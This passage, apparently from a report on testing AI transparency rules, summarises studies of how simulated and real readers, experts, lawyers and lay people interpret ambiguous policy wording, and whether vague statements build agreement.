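Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, compared simulated readers with real ones. They wrote 20 versions of a university policy on speech about harm or violence, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged the cases under each version. The researchers ranked the versions twice, once by how much these people disagreed and once by how much the simulated readers did. The two rankings had a moderate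 correlation of 0.48, so simulation may help a team find doubtful wording but can't replace asking people. Dong and colleagues warn that simulation could lend "a veneer of stakeholder consultation" to a process in which nobody was consulted.

### Tests with people from several groups

No published study appears to have asked developers, regulators, judges and affected people to apply the same AI transparency principle to the same cases. The experiment by Dong and colleagues has nearly the right design, but it compares political groups and concerns campus speech. It suggests that such a test needn't be expensive, since each participant received $6 for assessing 20 cases under two policies, which typically took 18 minutes. Recruiting judges would probably be much harder.

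The experiment also improved on a simple yes-or-no question by having participants say separately whether a policy permitted an action and whether it prohibited it. Someone who answered no to both counted as undecided, which raised the policy's ambiguity score. A transparency test could use the same method for cases that the rule may not cover.

In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, an earlier study of a related kind of text, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked nine questions about company privacy policies. They compared the answers of privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and online workers who represented typical internet users. All three groups shared an understanding of some practices for collecting and deleting data. They differed considerably in how they read the policies on data sharing, and the experts also disagreed with one another. A clearer notice might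 therefore need testing on specialists as well as on the public.

Lawyers may also read rules differently from lay people. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022) reports an experiment in 15 countries in which people decided whether various acts broke a rule. Legal experts kept closer to the rule's wording than lay people did and gave less weight to whether the act seemed morally wrong. A bank that tested its transparency rule only on lawyers could measure low entropy and still find that applicants expected something else.

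Dong and colleagues also tested whether vague wording helps opponents agree. In four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements didn't win more support across opposing groups. In data from a British experiment on political discussion, more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Both analyses used ambiguity scores from simulated readers. The participants were members of the public, and negotiators may behave differently, so the results don't show that the experts who wrote the EU's ethics guidelines could have agreed on a more precise text.
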